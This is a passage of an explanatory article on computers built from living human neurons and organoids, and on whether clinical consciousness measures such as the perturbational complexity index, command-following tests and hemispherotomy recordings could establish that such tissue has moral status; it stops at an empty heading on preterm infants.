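# Neural measurements and the moral status of biological computing systems

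## Computers made of living neurons, and how a measurement could bear on their moral status

A biological computing system is a set of living neurons connected to electronics so that the neurons' activity processes information. The neurons come from rodents or, increasingly, from human stem cells, and they live on a chip in warm nutrient fluid for weeks or months. Engineers are interested in these systems mainly because a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the data centres behind current artificial intelligence draw megawatts. Biologists use similar tissue to study how brains develop and fall ill. Both groups now face the questions of whether the tissue could have experiences, perhaps painful ones, and what people would owe it if it did. Talavera and Ulmann's engineering overview, *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), lists possible consciousness as the foremost ethical concern about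 such experiments.

*Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Dresden University of Technology, dates the field's first prototype to 2000, when researchers connected neurons from a lamprey, a jawless fish, to a mobile robot. Other groups then connected cultures of neurons to simulated animals and a flight simulator, and one art project used rat neurons to move ink markers across paper. The field drew wide public attention only in 2022, after Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, trained a culture to play the video game Pong.

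### From a skin cell to a network

Human neurons were once hard to obtain, because nobody takes them from a living brain without a medical reason. That changed about twenty years ago, when Shinya Yamanaka found a way to return mature cells to an immature state. Researchers can now take skin or blood from a volunteer, reprogramme the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (which can become almost any type of tissue) and use chemical signals to guide them into becoming neurons.

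The simplest thing to make from them is a flat culture, a thin layer of neurons that settle on a surface and connect to one another. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes in detail how to make one. The team grew neurons of two kinds, from the cortex and from the hippocampus (a region involved in memory), froze them after 30 or 40 days, and thawed them when a chip was ready. They placed a five-microlitre drop containing 200,000 cells on a surface that helps neurons stick. Some chips already carried a layer of astrocytes, the brain's support cells. A week later, the team added a drug for one day to stop the remaining cells from dividing. They then kept the cultures at body temperature, gave them fresh fluid three times a week, and waited 60 days for the network to mature enough to test.

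A neural organoid is a three-dimensional cluster of neural tissue, grown from stem cells, that reproduces some features of a brain region. In an organoid, the cells do more of the arranging themselves. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* describes the usual procedure. Researchers get stem cells to form a small sphere and embed it in a sticky material that supports its growth. They then either let it develop unguided or spend weeks or months feeding it particular molecules at particular times to steer it towards cortex, midbrain or spinal cord. The result is not guaranteed. Annie Kathuria, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, once produced brainstem organoids while trying to make a different type of nerve cell cluster.

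An assembloid is two or more organoids that researchers have fused, or connected so that they exchange signals. The organoids usually model different brain regions, so that researchers can study how the regions communicate. In July 2025, Kathuria's laboratory reported an assembloid that joined a brainstem organoid to organoids of other kinds. It was about the size of a small blueberry, and she regards it as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain.

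A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a culture of 200,000 neurons has one for every 430,000 in a brain. Organoids vary more in size. Smirnova and colleagues' *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), which set out a research programme for computing with organoids, describes standardized organoids that are less than half a millimetre across and contain fewer than 100,000 cells. Each is roughly a three-millionth of the size of a human brain. Other laboratories have grown organoids of three to five millimetres and kept them for over a year. Hindustan Times' *Spark notes* gives a range from tens of thousands of cells to a few million.

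### Electrode arrays and closed loops

An electrode array usually connects the tissue to the computer. It is a chip with many small electrodes that both record from the neurons lying on it and stimulate them. When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, or spike. Nearby electrodes detect the change in voltage outside the cell, and software records the time of the spike. To stimulate neurons, an electrode delivers a small pulse of current that can make the neurons around it fire. The experimenter chooses the strength, duration and frequency of the pulses and which electrodes deliver them. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025) describes such arrays as the principal interface for organoids too, whatever their architecture.

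Cortical Labs' commercial device has 59 electrodes, according to Schottlender and colleagues, so a culture of 200,000 neurons has about 3,400 neurons per electrode. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, uses eight electrodes per organoid. Any measure of neural activity in these systems is therefore based on a sparse sample, which in organoids comes mostly from the outside of the tissue.

In a closed loop, the neurons' activity changes a simulated or real environment and the result comes back to them as stimulation. The task that Zhou and colleagues used makes the cycle easy to follow. A simulated agent stands in a grid of six squares by six and has to find food, guided by an odour. At each step:

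1. The computer works out whether the odour is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind.
2. It encodes the answer as a rate of pulses and delivers them all in one central region of the chip: slowest for left, faster for ahead, fastest for right or behind.
3. The neurons respond, and their activity spreads in a way that depends on how they are connected at that moment.
4. The computer decodes the response. It counts spikes in three outer regions, each of which stands for one move (forward, turn left, turn right), and moves the agent accordingly.
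5. It scores the move and sends feedback, a structured pattern of stimulation after a good outcome and a random one after a bad outcome.

Then the cycle repeats. The encoding and decoding rules stay fixed during an experiment, so any improvement in performance must come from changes in the neurons.

Some biological computing systems have an open-loop design, in which electronics stimulate the tissue and record its activity, but that activity does not affect what stimulation the tissue receives next. Reservoir computing often works this way. The engineer uses the tissue as a source of varied responses and trains ordinary software to interpret them.

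### What is in use in 2026

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a device about the size of a shoebox that holds a culture on a chip, and also rents out access to cultures over the internet. Most of the device is life support, including temperature control and waste filtration, which can keep the cells alive for up to six months, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers—powered by live brain cells*. Hindustan Times reports a price of $35,000 and upwards, or $2,100 a month for remote use. Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟*, an Arabic account of reporting in *Nature*, gives about 40 customers, with some 4,000 people waiting to use the technology.

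FinalSpark keeps organoids in its own laboratory in Switzerland and gives researchers remote access to them. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) presented the service in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*. FinalSpark's *INSTANT ACCESS TO HUMAN NEURONS* advertises round-the-clock access, with which a researcher anywhere can write a Python program that stimulates an organoid and records the response in real time. The Dresden survey's table gives the organoids' lifespan as two to twelve weeks, though Talavera and Ulmann give a figure nearer to 100 days.

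In August 2026 the National University of Singapore, the data centre operator DayOne and Cortical Labs showed a larger installation, a rack of twenty CL1 units. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 800,000 neurons per unit and so 16 million in the rack, about as many as in a frog's brain. That comparison is doubtful because published counts differ widely. Zhou and colleagues, several of whom work for the manufacturer, put 200,000 cells on a chip. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* also gives 200,000 and attributes larger numbers to coverage of the earlier Pong system. At 200,000 per unit, the rack holds 4 million neurons, about a quarter as many as a frog's brain. The Dresden survey, however, lists about 8 million for a single CL1. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many cells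 survive in a working unit. The same TechSpot report describes plans for 120 units in Melbourne and as many as 1,000 in Singapore.

University laboratories also build their own systems. Princeton Engineering's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing* describes about 70,000 neurons grown through a three-dimensional mesh of electrodes, which can record from inside the network. *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* (2026) reports that researchers at Tohoku University trained cultured neurons to generate complex signals over time. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, describes forebrain organoids a millimetre wide whose responses could be used to identify Braille characters, with up to 83% accuracy when several organoids were combined. "Read" in that headline means that different characters produced responses different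 enough to sort.

### What the tissue lacks

None of these systems has a blood supply. Oxygen and nutrients soak in from the surrounding fluid, and in a three-dimensional cluster too little reaches the inner cells. Talavera and Ulmann write that this leads to stress, tissue death, limited maturation and a short life. They compare present organoids, at best, to the early stages of an embryonic brain. A flat culture is thin enough to avoid most of these problems, but it lacks the layered architecture of the cortex.

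The tissue also has no body, and so no eyes, skin, gut or muscles. Input reaches the neurons only as current through electrodes or as a chemical in the fluid. A machine regulates temperature and waste, a job an animal's own brain would share.

Organoids also lack most of the brain. Cortical organoids have no brainstem, brainstem organoids have no cortex, and no laboratory can grow an organoid of the whole brain. Hank Greely, a Stanford University law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that architecture matters even more than size, since organoids are parts of a whole, as a stairwell is part of a skyscraper. Assembloids narrow this gap somewhat.

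Organoids resemble the brain much more closely at the scale of single cells. Smirnova and colleagues report that organoids have working synapses and a cell density similar to that of a living brain. They also report that about 40% of the nerve fibres in one type of organoid were insulated with myelin, compared with about 50% in the human brain. Organoids older than nine months show some traits that brain cells usually acquire after birth. Organoids are therefore human neural tissue in a fairly full sense, although the tissue is not organized into a brain.

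### Consciousness, valence, sentience and moral status

Some of the disagreement about these systems is about words. According to the title of the article on the Pong experiment, the neurons "exhibit sentience". Talavera and Ulmann also say that such cultures have a basic form of sentience, but add that this does not amount to consciousness. Ethicists usually use "sentience" to mean a kind of consciousness, which rules out sentience without consciousness. Smirnova and colleagues warn that words for human capabilities do not transfer directly to simple cultures, and say that they use these words for the basic functions underlying those capabilities.

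Consciousness, in the sense that matters for ethics, is subjective experience of any kind. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, which requires neither intelligence nor self-awareness. For example, a person who is half asleep and aware of only a low hum is conscious.

Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience. The hum may have none, if the sleeper neither likes nor minds it, whereas a toothache feels very bad. An entity that experienced only such a neutral hum would be conscious, but nothing would ever feel good or bad to it. Engineers' vocabulary can obscure this distinction. Zhou and colleagues speak of "reward", but they define reinforcing feedback by outcomes that are favourable "from the perspective of the designer". FinalSpark's users can expose organoids to dopamine and serotonin, which National Geographic calls feel-good neurotransmitters.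 That name comes from the chemicals' effects in whole people, and their presence in a dish leaves open whether anything there feels good.

Sentience is a being's capacity for experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. A being can be sentient without having any such experience at the moment. For example, a patient who experiences nothing during an operation under general anaesthetic is still sentient, and she may well hurt when she wakes up.

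An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe something to the entity itself. Two people can agree that a mouse is sentient and in pain but disagree about its moral status. One thinks they owe it to the mouse to stop the pain, while the other thinks cruelty to mice is wrong only because it makes people callous. Similarly, a laboratory may owe it to the person who donated skin cells to use them only as she agreed. This duty is to the donor, so it would hold even if an organoid grown from the cells felt nothing.

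### The inference in five steps

Getting from a recording to a duty takes an inference with several parts:

1. Researchers measure some quantity in the tissue.
2. In people, that quantity tracks consciousness.
3. It tracks consciousness in this tissue too.
4. The consciousness that it indicates is of a kind that matters morally.
5. Others owe certain treatment to an entity with consciousness of that kind.

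Suppose a laboratory sends a pulse into an organoid and calculates a high perturbational complexity index, which measures how widespread and varied a brain's response to direct stimulation is. That value belongs to step 1, and another laboratory can try to reproduce it. Step 2 concerns patients and volunteers, many of whom can say afterwards whether they were aware of anything. Step 3 concerns tissue that cannot report whether it is aware, so the support for it has to be indirect. Like the first two steps, it is still an empirical claim, and its truth does not depend on anyone's values.

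If one of the steps fails, the measurement has not established a duty. The tissue could still have moral status, since there could be other evidence that it is conscious or other reasons to protect it. A low reading would prove that the tissue is not conscious only if consciousness in it required a high value, which is a further claim.

Step 5 is a moral premise. Someone who knew when every neuron in the dish fired, and what it was like to be the dish, if it was like anything, would still need a view about how people ought to act. Two researchers may accept the first four steps on the same data and disagree about the fifth without either having misread a recording. They may also disagree about what "certain treatment" includes. It might mean only avoiding some kinds of stimulation, or it might also cover the routine replacement of a culture after six months.

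Step 4 combines factual and moral questions. Whether an experience has valence and how intense it is are factual questions, even if they are hard to answer, while which of those features counts is a moral question. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and suffering count needs evidence of valence before accepting step 4, and a measure of consciousness in general does not provide it. The first three steps are enough for someone who thinks that any experience counts, even the hum.

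## Measures of consciousness developed on human patients

The second step of that inference is that some measurable quantity tracks consciousness in people. The evidence for this comes mostly from hospital patients. Some patients who survive a severe brain injury come out of their coma, open their eyes, and sleep and wake, but move only by reflex. Neurologists call this a vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Patients in a minimally conscious state may follow a moving object with their eyes, or obey a simple command on one day and not on the next. People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but can move little except their eyes.

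These conditions are easy to confuse. A bedside examination depends on the patient's ability to respond, and an injury can destroy that ability while leaving awareness intact. Because the diagnosis can affect whether doctors and relatives withdraw life support, neurologists have looked for signs of consciousness that require no movement. They can stimulate the cortex directly and measure how complex its response is. They can also ask the patient to imagine doing something and look for the matching brain activity. Direct stimulation is the more relevant method for tissue in a dish, which cannot hear or understand instructions.

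### How PCI works

Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They started from two features of experience. An experience is unified, so someone who watches a red ball roll past does not experience the red separately from the movement. It is also specific, because it differs from countless other experiences she could have had. The team expected the underlying brain activity to have matching features, with different areas of the cortex affecting one another (integration) and each responding in its own way (differentiation). Giulio Tononi, a member of the team, had developed this idea in his integrated information theory, but the index can be tested on patients whether or not the theory is true.

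Integration and differentiation can each occur without consciousness. In a generalized seizure, much of the cortex is active in synchrony, but the patient is unconscious. If neurons all fired at random, their activity would be highly differentiated but not integrated. According to Casali and colleagues, older measures captured only one of the two features and did not classify individual patients reliably.

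The measurement starts with transcranial magnetic stimulation. A researcher holds a coil against the scalp, and a brief magnetic pulse induces an electric field that makes the neurons underneath fire. The researcher repeats the pulse 150 to 250 times while 60 electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint voltage changes produced by brain activity. Averaging the recordings keeps the signal that consistently follows the pulse and cancels most of the rest.

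Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain. Software therefore uses a simplified model of the head to estimate, from the electrode signals, how much current flowed at each of a thousand or more points on the cortex during the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. A statistical test then checks whether the current at each point and moment is larger than chance fluctuation would explain. The software records a 1 if it is and a 0 if it isn't, producing a matrix with a row for every point on the cortex and a column for every moment.

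Researchers then measure how far an algorithm can compress the matrix. If the response stays close to the coil, the matrix is almost all zeros and compresses well. It also compresses well if many areas switch on and off together, because its rows are nearly identical. It compresses poorly only if many areas respond in different ways.

The team used the Lempel-Ziv method, which is related to the algorithms behind file compression. It reads the matrix as one long string of digits. At each step it copies the longest stretch it can from what it has already read, adds the next digit, and counts the result as one pattern. The total number of patterns is *c*.

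A longer string usually contains more patterns, and so does a string with a more even mix of zeros and ones. The last step, normalization, corrects for both:

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here *L* is the number of entries in the matrix and *H* is their entropy, which is 1 when half the entries are ones and approaches 0 when nearly all the entries are the same. If *p* is the share of ones, then H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). When *L* is large, a random matrix with the same *L* and *p* has about L · H / log₂(L) patterns. PCI is the number of patterns in the brain's response divided by this number.

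### A worked example

Suppose the matrix had only 16 entries, which read 0001101001000101 when written in a row. The algorithm divides them like this:

0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

The first 0 is new. The algorithm can then copy 0 twice but has to add a 1, which gives 001. It continues this way until it reaches 101, which has occurred before but counts as the sixth pattern because the string ends there. Six of the 16 entries are ones, so H is about 0.954. Since log₂(16) is 4, PCI is 6 × 4 / (16 × 0.954), or about 1.57.

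The string 0101010101010101 is much more regular:

0 | 1 | 01010101010101

Everything after the first two digits is a copy. There are three patterns and H is exactly 1, so PCI is 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75.

Both values are higher than any Casali and colleagues found in a person, but only because the strings are so short. The comparison with a random string works well only when L is large, and short strings can score above 1. A real matrix has more than 100,000 entries. An alternating string of 100,000 digits would still have only three patterns, so its PCI would be about 0.0005, whereas a random string of that length would score close to 1.

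Healthy, awake people have an average PCI of 0.55. If researchers simply compressed a raw recording, random noise would score higher than a conscious brain. The pulse and the statistical threshold are meant to prevent this. Muscle activity and electrical noise are not consistently timed to the pulse, so averaging removes most of them, and the threshold removes much of what remains. PCI then reflects activity that the pulse caused and that spread between areas. Compressing spontaneous activity, whether from a brain or a culture, gives a number that may not reflect activity spreading in this way.

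A weak response can leave almost every entry at 0. H is then tiny, and dividing by it can turn a few accidental 1s into a high score. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, dealt with this by setting PCI to zero whenever H was 0.08 or less.

### Tests on people who could describe their experiences

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 recording sessions with 52 people. Thirty-two were healthy volunteers, and the team recorded 24 of them while awake and also in deep (non-REM) sleep or under one of three anaesthetics.

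One volunteer's results show why integration and differentiation both matter. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse activated many areas at different times, and PCI was 0.51. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief response near the coil. A stronger pulse produced a large wave in which many areas were active together for a few hundred milliseconds. This wave involved far more of the cortex than the brief response did, but PCI was still only slightly above 0.2.

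| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Partial sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
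| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |

The values for healthy people who were awake did not overlap with those for deep sleep or anaesthesia. The location of the pulse on the cortex and its strength made no significant difference, as long as it produced a response. The awake and unconscious responses began to differ about 100 milliseconds after the pulse, which is roughly how long a sensory experience takes to develop.

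The anaesthesia results have a weakness, however, because the team classified volunteers as unconscious when they no longer reacted to mild shaking. An index that tracked only the ability to react would have separated the groups just as well. One volunteer's sleep recordings counted against this explanation. PCI was 0.39 as the volunteer dozed off and rose to 0.46 in REM sleep, which is within the range for people who are awake. Sleepers hardly react to anything during REM sleep, but this volunteer described a dream on waking.

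That was a single person, and Casali and colleagues called for more tests on people who are conscious but cut off from their surroundings. They suggested ketamine, an anaesthetic that often causes vivid dreams. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) ran this test in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*. All three drugs made people unresponsive. Under propofol and xenon, the cortex's response to the pulse was simple, and nobody reported an experience after waking. Under ketamine, the response was complex, and everyone reported long, vivid dreams. This is probably the best evidence that PCI tracks experience rather than behaviour, because people were unresponsive under all three drugs but PCI was higher under the one that produced dreams. However, ketamine might make cortical responses more complex in a way unrelated to the dreams.

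PCI does not measure valence, so a high value does not distinguish a pleasant dream from a nightmare.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, turned the index into a test with a fixed cut-off. They used a benchmark group of 150 healthy or brain-injured people, all of whom could communicate and so confirm whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions (being awake, dreaming or under ketamine) from the unconscious ones (deep sleep and other anaesthetics) without error.

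The perfect score is somewhat inflated, because the team chose the cut-off that best separated these same recordings. A fairer test is to apply the same cut-off to other people.

### Patients who cannot answer

Casarotto and colleagues applied the cut-off to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7%) scored above it. These patients had shown some sign of awareness at the bedside, so a high score was the correct result.

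The other 43 were in a vegetative state. In 13 of them, the pulse produced no measurable response. Another 21 had low scores, and nine scored above 0.31, in the range of people who are conscious. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour, which the bedside examination would have missed. Alternatively, PCI may be high in some unconscious people with brain injuries, which would make these nine false positives. The scores fit both explanations, and the patients could not say whether they were conscious.

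Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the study in Moscow with the same cut-off of 0.31. The two researchers who analysed the recordings did not know the patients' diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, as did four of 11 in a vegetative state. Across the two studies, 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients (94%) and 13 of 54 vegetative patients (24%) scored above it.

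Later recovery might help show what a high score means in a vegetative patient, but there is little information about it. The Moscow team had six-month outcomes for three of its four high-scoring vegetative patients. One had progressed to a minimally conscious state and two had not improved. These outcomes are compatible with both interpretations, since a conscious patient may not recover and an unconscious patient may wake up later.

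Low scores are also hard to interpret. Three of the 50 minimally conscious patients had low scores despite showing signs of awareness. Casali and colleagues warned that a pulse to damaged cortex may produce no response even if the rest of the brain works, so a score of zero can reflect damage only at the place stimulated. Researchers usually stimulate several places and use the highest score, but half the Moscow patients were stimulated at only one place because of injury or fatigue. The Moscow team acknowledges that some scores may therefore be too low.

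Despite these problems, stimulation seems to work better than recording the brain at rest. Large slow EEG waves are typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia, so they look like a sign of unconsciousness. But in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found minimally conscious patients whose resting EEG was dominated by slow waves but whose PCI was high. All the minimally conscious patients in that study had PCI values that indicated a capacity for consciousness, in agreement with their behaviour. Some minimally conscious patients in Moscow also had high scores despite severely abnormal resting EEG.

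*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation for the low scores of many vegetative patients. In an OFF-period, cortical neurons briefly fall silent together, as they do in deep sleep. If neurons fall silent right after responding to a pulse, they cannot pass on its effects. On this account, the cortex may still have many of its neurons and connections but be stuck in a mode of activity that prevents complex responses. If so, some of these patients could recover.

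PCI has been only partly adopted in medicine. Sinitsyn and colleagues noted in 2020 that guidelines for diagnosing disorders of consciousness had begun to include it but gave it modest weight. Examining one patient took them up to three hours and required a magnetic stimulator, a brain scan to guide the coil, and specialists to analyse the data. *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* (2024) describes a newer version, PCI-ST, that performs about as well and is much faster to compute. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), another review of the method, by an international expert group, presents direct stimulation as a way to examine communication within the brain when damage has blocked both the senses and movement, and when the patient cannot take part in a task.

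### Following commands without moving

The other approach asks the patient to take part. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) recounts the case that made it famous. In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. While a functional MRI scanner detected changes in blood flow in her brain, they told her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her home. Each instruction produced activity in particular regions, and the patterns resembled those of healthy volunteers who had followed the same instructions.

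Neurologists now call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. The patient does not visibly move in response to commands, but her brain activity shows that she is carrying them out. Researchers can also detect it at the bedside, using EEG. For example, they ask the patient to imagine opening and closing a hand, then use a computer to look for consistent differences in the EEG between the periods when she should be doing so and periods of rest.

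Brains process some speech without any experience of hearing it, so a word such as "tennis" might trigger activity automatically. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* (2019) distinguishes patients who carry out commands from patients whose brains respond to language but who show no evidence of conscious processing. The main difference is that carrying out a command requires the patient to understand the instruction, remember it, keep following it, often for minutes, and then stop when asked. An automatic reaction to a word would be unlikely to last that long or to start and stop on cue. Following commands is therefore strong evidence of consciousness, although this assumes that people cannot do such things unconsciously.

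*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study. It covers 353 adults, with data collected at six centres in several countries between 2006 and 2023. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) showed brain responses to them on fMRI, EEG or both. An early large study had found a rate of about 10%.

The 25% includes people who were already known to have some awareness. A patient whose eyes follow a moving object but who obeys no commands counts as minimally conscious. The group included 101 such patients, and 32 of them responded to the imagery tasks. The other 140 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, which means that their behaviour gave no sign of consciousness. Twenty-eight of them (20%) responded, and for these patients the test changed the conclusion about whether they were conscious.

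Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who did follow commands, or speak intelligibly, at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38%) showed a response in the scanner or on EEG, so the tests missed most of these patients, who were certainly conscious. Even some healthy volunteers produced no detectable response, with detection rates of 70 to 100% across the centres' earlier studies.

Part of the explanation is that the tasks are hard. Imagining tennis for half a minute at a time takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. Researchers also set strict statistical thresholds because they would rather miss a real response than report a false one. Patients' alertness fluctuates too. A positive result is much stronger evidence of consciousness than a negative result is of its absence. Someone who fails the test may be unconscious, but may also be asleep, deaf, confused, unable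 to understand the language, or unwilling to take part.

The functional MRI and EEG results hardly agreed. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.02 and 0.04. Among patients without visible responses, 46% of those who had both tests responded on at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only functional MRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. The share of patients who responded also varied from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients. The overall figure of 25% is therefore a poor estimate of how common the condition is in general, but it is enough to establish that some behaviourally unresponsive patients follow commands and that the condition is not rare.

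These failures are also informative for researchers studying tissue that could not take such a test. The patients had human brains, understood speech and were following commands the same week, but a scanner test designed for people like them detected nothing in most of them.

### A hemisphere cut off from the rest of the brain

Some epilepsy patients have living cortex in a situation rather like that of an organoid. When severe seizures come from one damaged hemisphere and drugs do not control them, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherotomy. They remove some of the damaged tissue and cut nearly all the nerve fibres that link the hemisphere with the rest of the brain, so that the seizures can no longer spread. Much of the hemisphere stays in the skull with its blood supply, but it receives no information from the senses and cannot control any muscles.

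Hemispherotomy differs from "split-brain" surgery, in which surgeons cut the connection between the hemispheres but leave each one linked to the body. A split-brain patient's right hemisphere can, for instance, make the left hand point at a picture. After a hemispherotomy, the isolated hemisphere cannot produce movements like this. The patient is awake and can talk, but her speech comes from the other hemisphere, which has no access to what happens in the isolated one. If she says she feels fine, she is therefore reporting on only half of her cortex.

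Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in 2020 whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", a conscious system that receives no input from the world or the body and cannot express itself. Massimini also led the development of PCI. Their question also applies to organoids and to brains that researchers keep alive outside the body. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) points out that both are hard to study in living conditions, whereas hemispherotomy patients already attend hospitals.

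The most detailed recordings come from *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), a study of ten children. The researchers recorded EEG while the children were awake, before and after surgery, and excluded epileptic activity from the analysis. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced prominent slow waves, fewer than two per second. The researchers also calculated the spectral exponent, which measures how steeply signal strength falls from slow to fast frequencies. A steep fall is typical of unconscious states. In the isolated cortex, the exponent reached values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

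They then compared the children with others they had recorded awake and asleep. The connected hemisphere matched wakefulness and the isolated one matched deep sleep. Comparing the two hemispheres is a good test because both were in the same child at the same moment, exposed to the same blood and drugs. The recordings from before surgery also make it harder to attribute the slow waves entirely to the original disease.

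An earlier functional MRI study is consistent with this result. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) concluded that the isolated hemisphere has a lower level of consciousness. However, the 2026 study found that the isolated hemisphere retains activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that are active together when a person rests and lets her mind wander. Some of the organization that accompanies ordinary inner life therefore survives without any input or output.

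The two findings are compatible, because regions can remain coordinated with one another while the cortex as a whole is in a sleep-like state. Casali and colleagues listed default-network connectivity among the measures that differ between groups of conscious and unconscious patients but are less reliable for individuals. The slow waves therefore seem to be the stronger evidence, and they count against awareness in the isolated hemisphere.

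Slow waves do not rule out consciousness in the isolated hemisphere, since some minimally conscious patients have slow waves in their resting EEG and a high PCI. The 2025 study measured spontaneous activity, and measuring the hemisphere's response to a magnetic pulse would be a more direct test. If its neurons fall silent after each burst of activity, as Rosanova and colleagues describe in vegetative patients, the response should be simple. A complex response would be much more troubling, because the hemisphere would then meet the standard for consciousness in patients but have no way to communicate.

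The comparison with organoids has limits. The children's cortex had developed inside a body and had spent years seeing, hearing and moving before the operation, which no organoid has done. It also has a mature structure and a blood supply. It still falls into a sleep-like state after the operation, which suggests that well-developed cortical tissue is not enough for wake-like activity. The operation cuts the connections to the brainstem, which helps keep the cortex awake, and to the other hemisphere and the senses all at once, so the recordings cannot show which missing connection causes the slow waves or whether artificial input could replace it.

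### Reports as the anchor

Researchers cannot observe consciousness directly. Lavazza (2021) explains in *'Consciousnessoids'* that they detect it primarily through what people say about their experiences, and identify its neural correlates by comparing those reports with brain recordings. Researchers validated PCI in the same way. The ketamine result is informative only because people woke up and described their dreams, and Casarotto and colleagues chose their benchmark group because its members could talk.

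Reports provide better evidence of consciousness than of its absence. Someone who describes a dream almost certainly had one, but someone who remembers nothing after an anaesthetic may have had experiences and forgotten them. Midazolam, one of the drugs in the 2013 study, impairs memory. Some of the low values that researchers attribute to unconsciousness could therefore come from people who were conscious but formed no memories. The values are similarly low in deep sleep and under several very different drugs, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

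The link to reports weakens as researchers move away from the benchmark group. Minimally conscious patients cannot describe their experiences, but they do things that conscious people do, and some later recover enough to speak. Vegetative patients who follow commands in a scanner communicate in a limited sense, since their brain activity changes in response to a request. For a vegetative patient with a high PCI and no response to commands, doctors have to assume that the relation found in other human brains also holds in hers, though she might recover and tell them something about it. Activity in an isolated hemisphere can never be reported, because the operation removed every route by which it could reach the patient's speech or the memories the patient can talk about.

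## Electrical activity recorded from cultures and organoids

Neurons in a dish fire without any stimulus. Within weeks they connect and begin to fire together, and an electrode array can record their activity for as long as the tissue lives. These recordings are the closest equivalent to a patient's EEG, so researchers have compared the two. A few have also stimulated the tissue with a pulse and analysed the response. Researchers cannot check either result against a subject's report of experience.

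### Bursts at two months, a rhythm at six

Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids*, recorded four minutes of spontaneous activity from human cortical organoids once a week for ten months. They placed two or three organoids in each of eight wells, with 64 electrodes under each well.

At two months the organoids were silent most of the time. About every 20 seconds, nearly all the active electrodes recorded a burst of firing at the same time, and the intervals between bursts were almost perfectly regular. From four months, bursts had a second peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after the first. By six months a burst could contain several peaks, at a rate of two or three per second. The bursts then became less regular.

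The team used drugs to find out what produced this rhythm. When they blocked the receptors for glutamate, the main chemical with which neurons excite one another, the bursts stopped. When they blocked the effects of GABA, the main inhibitory chemical, the bursts continued but the later peaks disappeared. The rhythm therefore depended on both excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Simpler balls of neurons did not produce it. These results are good evidence that the organoids had formed functioning networks.

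The growing irregularity is harder to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues treat it as a sign of increasing complexity. They measured it by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between bursts by their mean, and the result rose from about 0 at two months to about 1 at ten months. But bursts at purely random times would also give a value of 1, so the increase could mean that the network has a richer repertoire of activity or only that it is less predictable. The team also mentions more ordinary explanations, such as small initial differences between organoids and the way they sat on the electrodes.

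### The comparison with preterm infants

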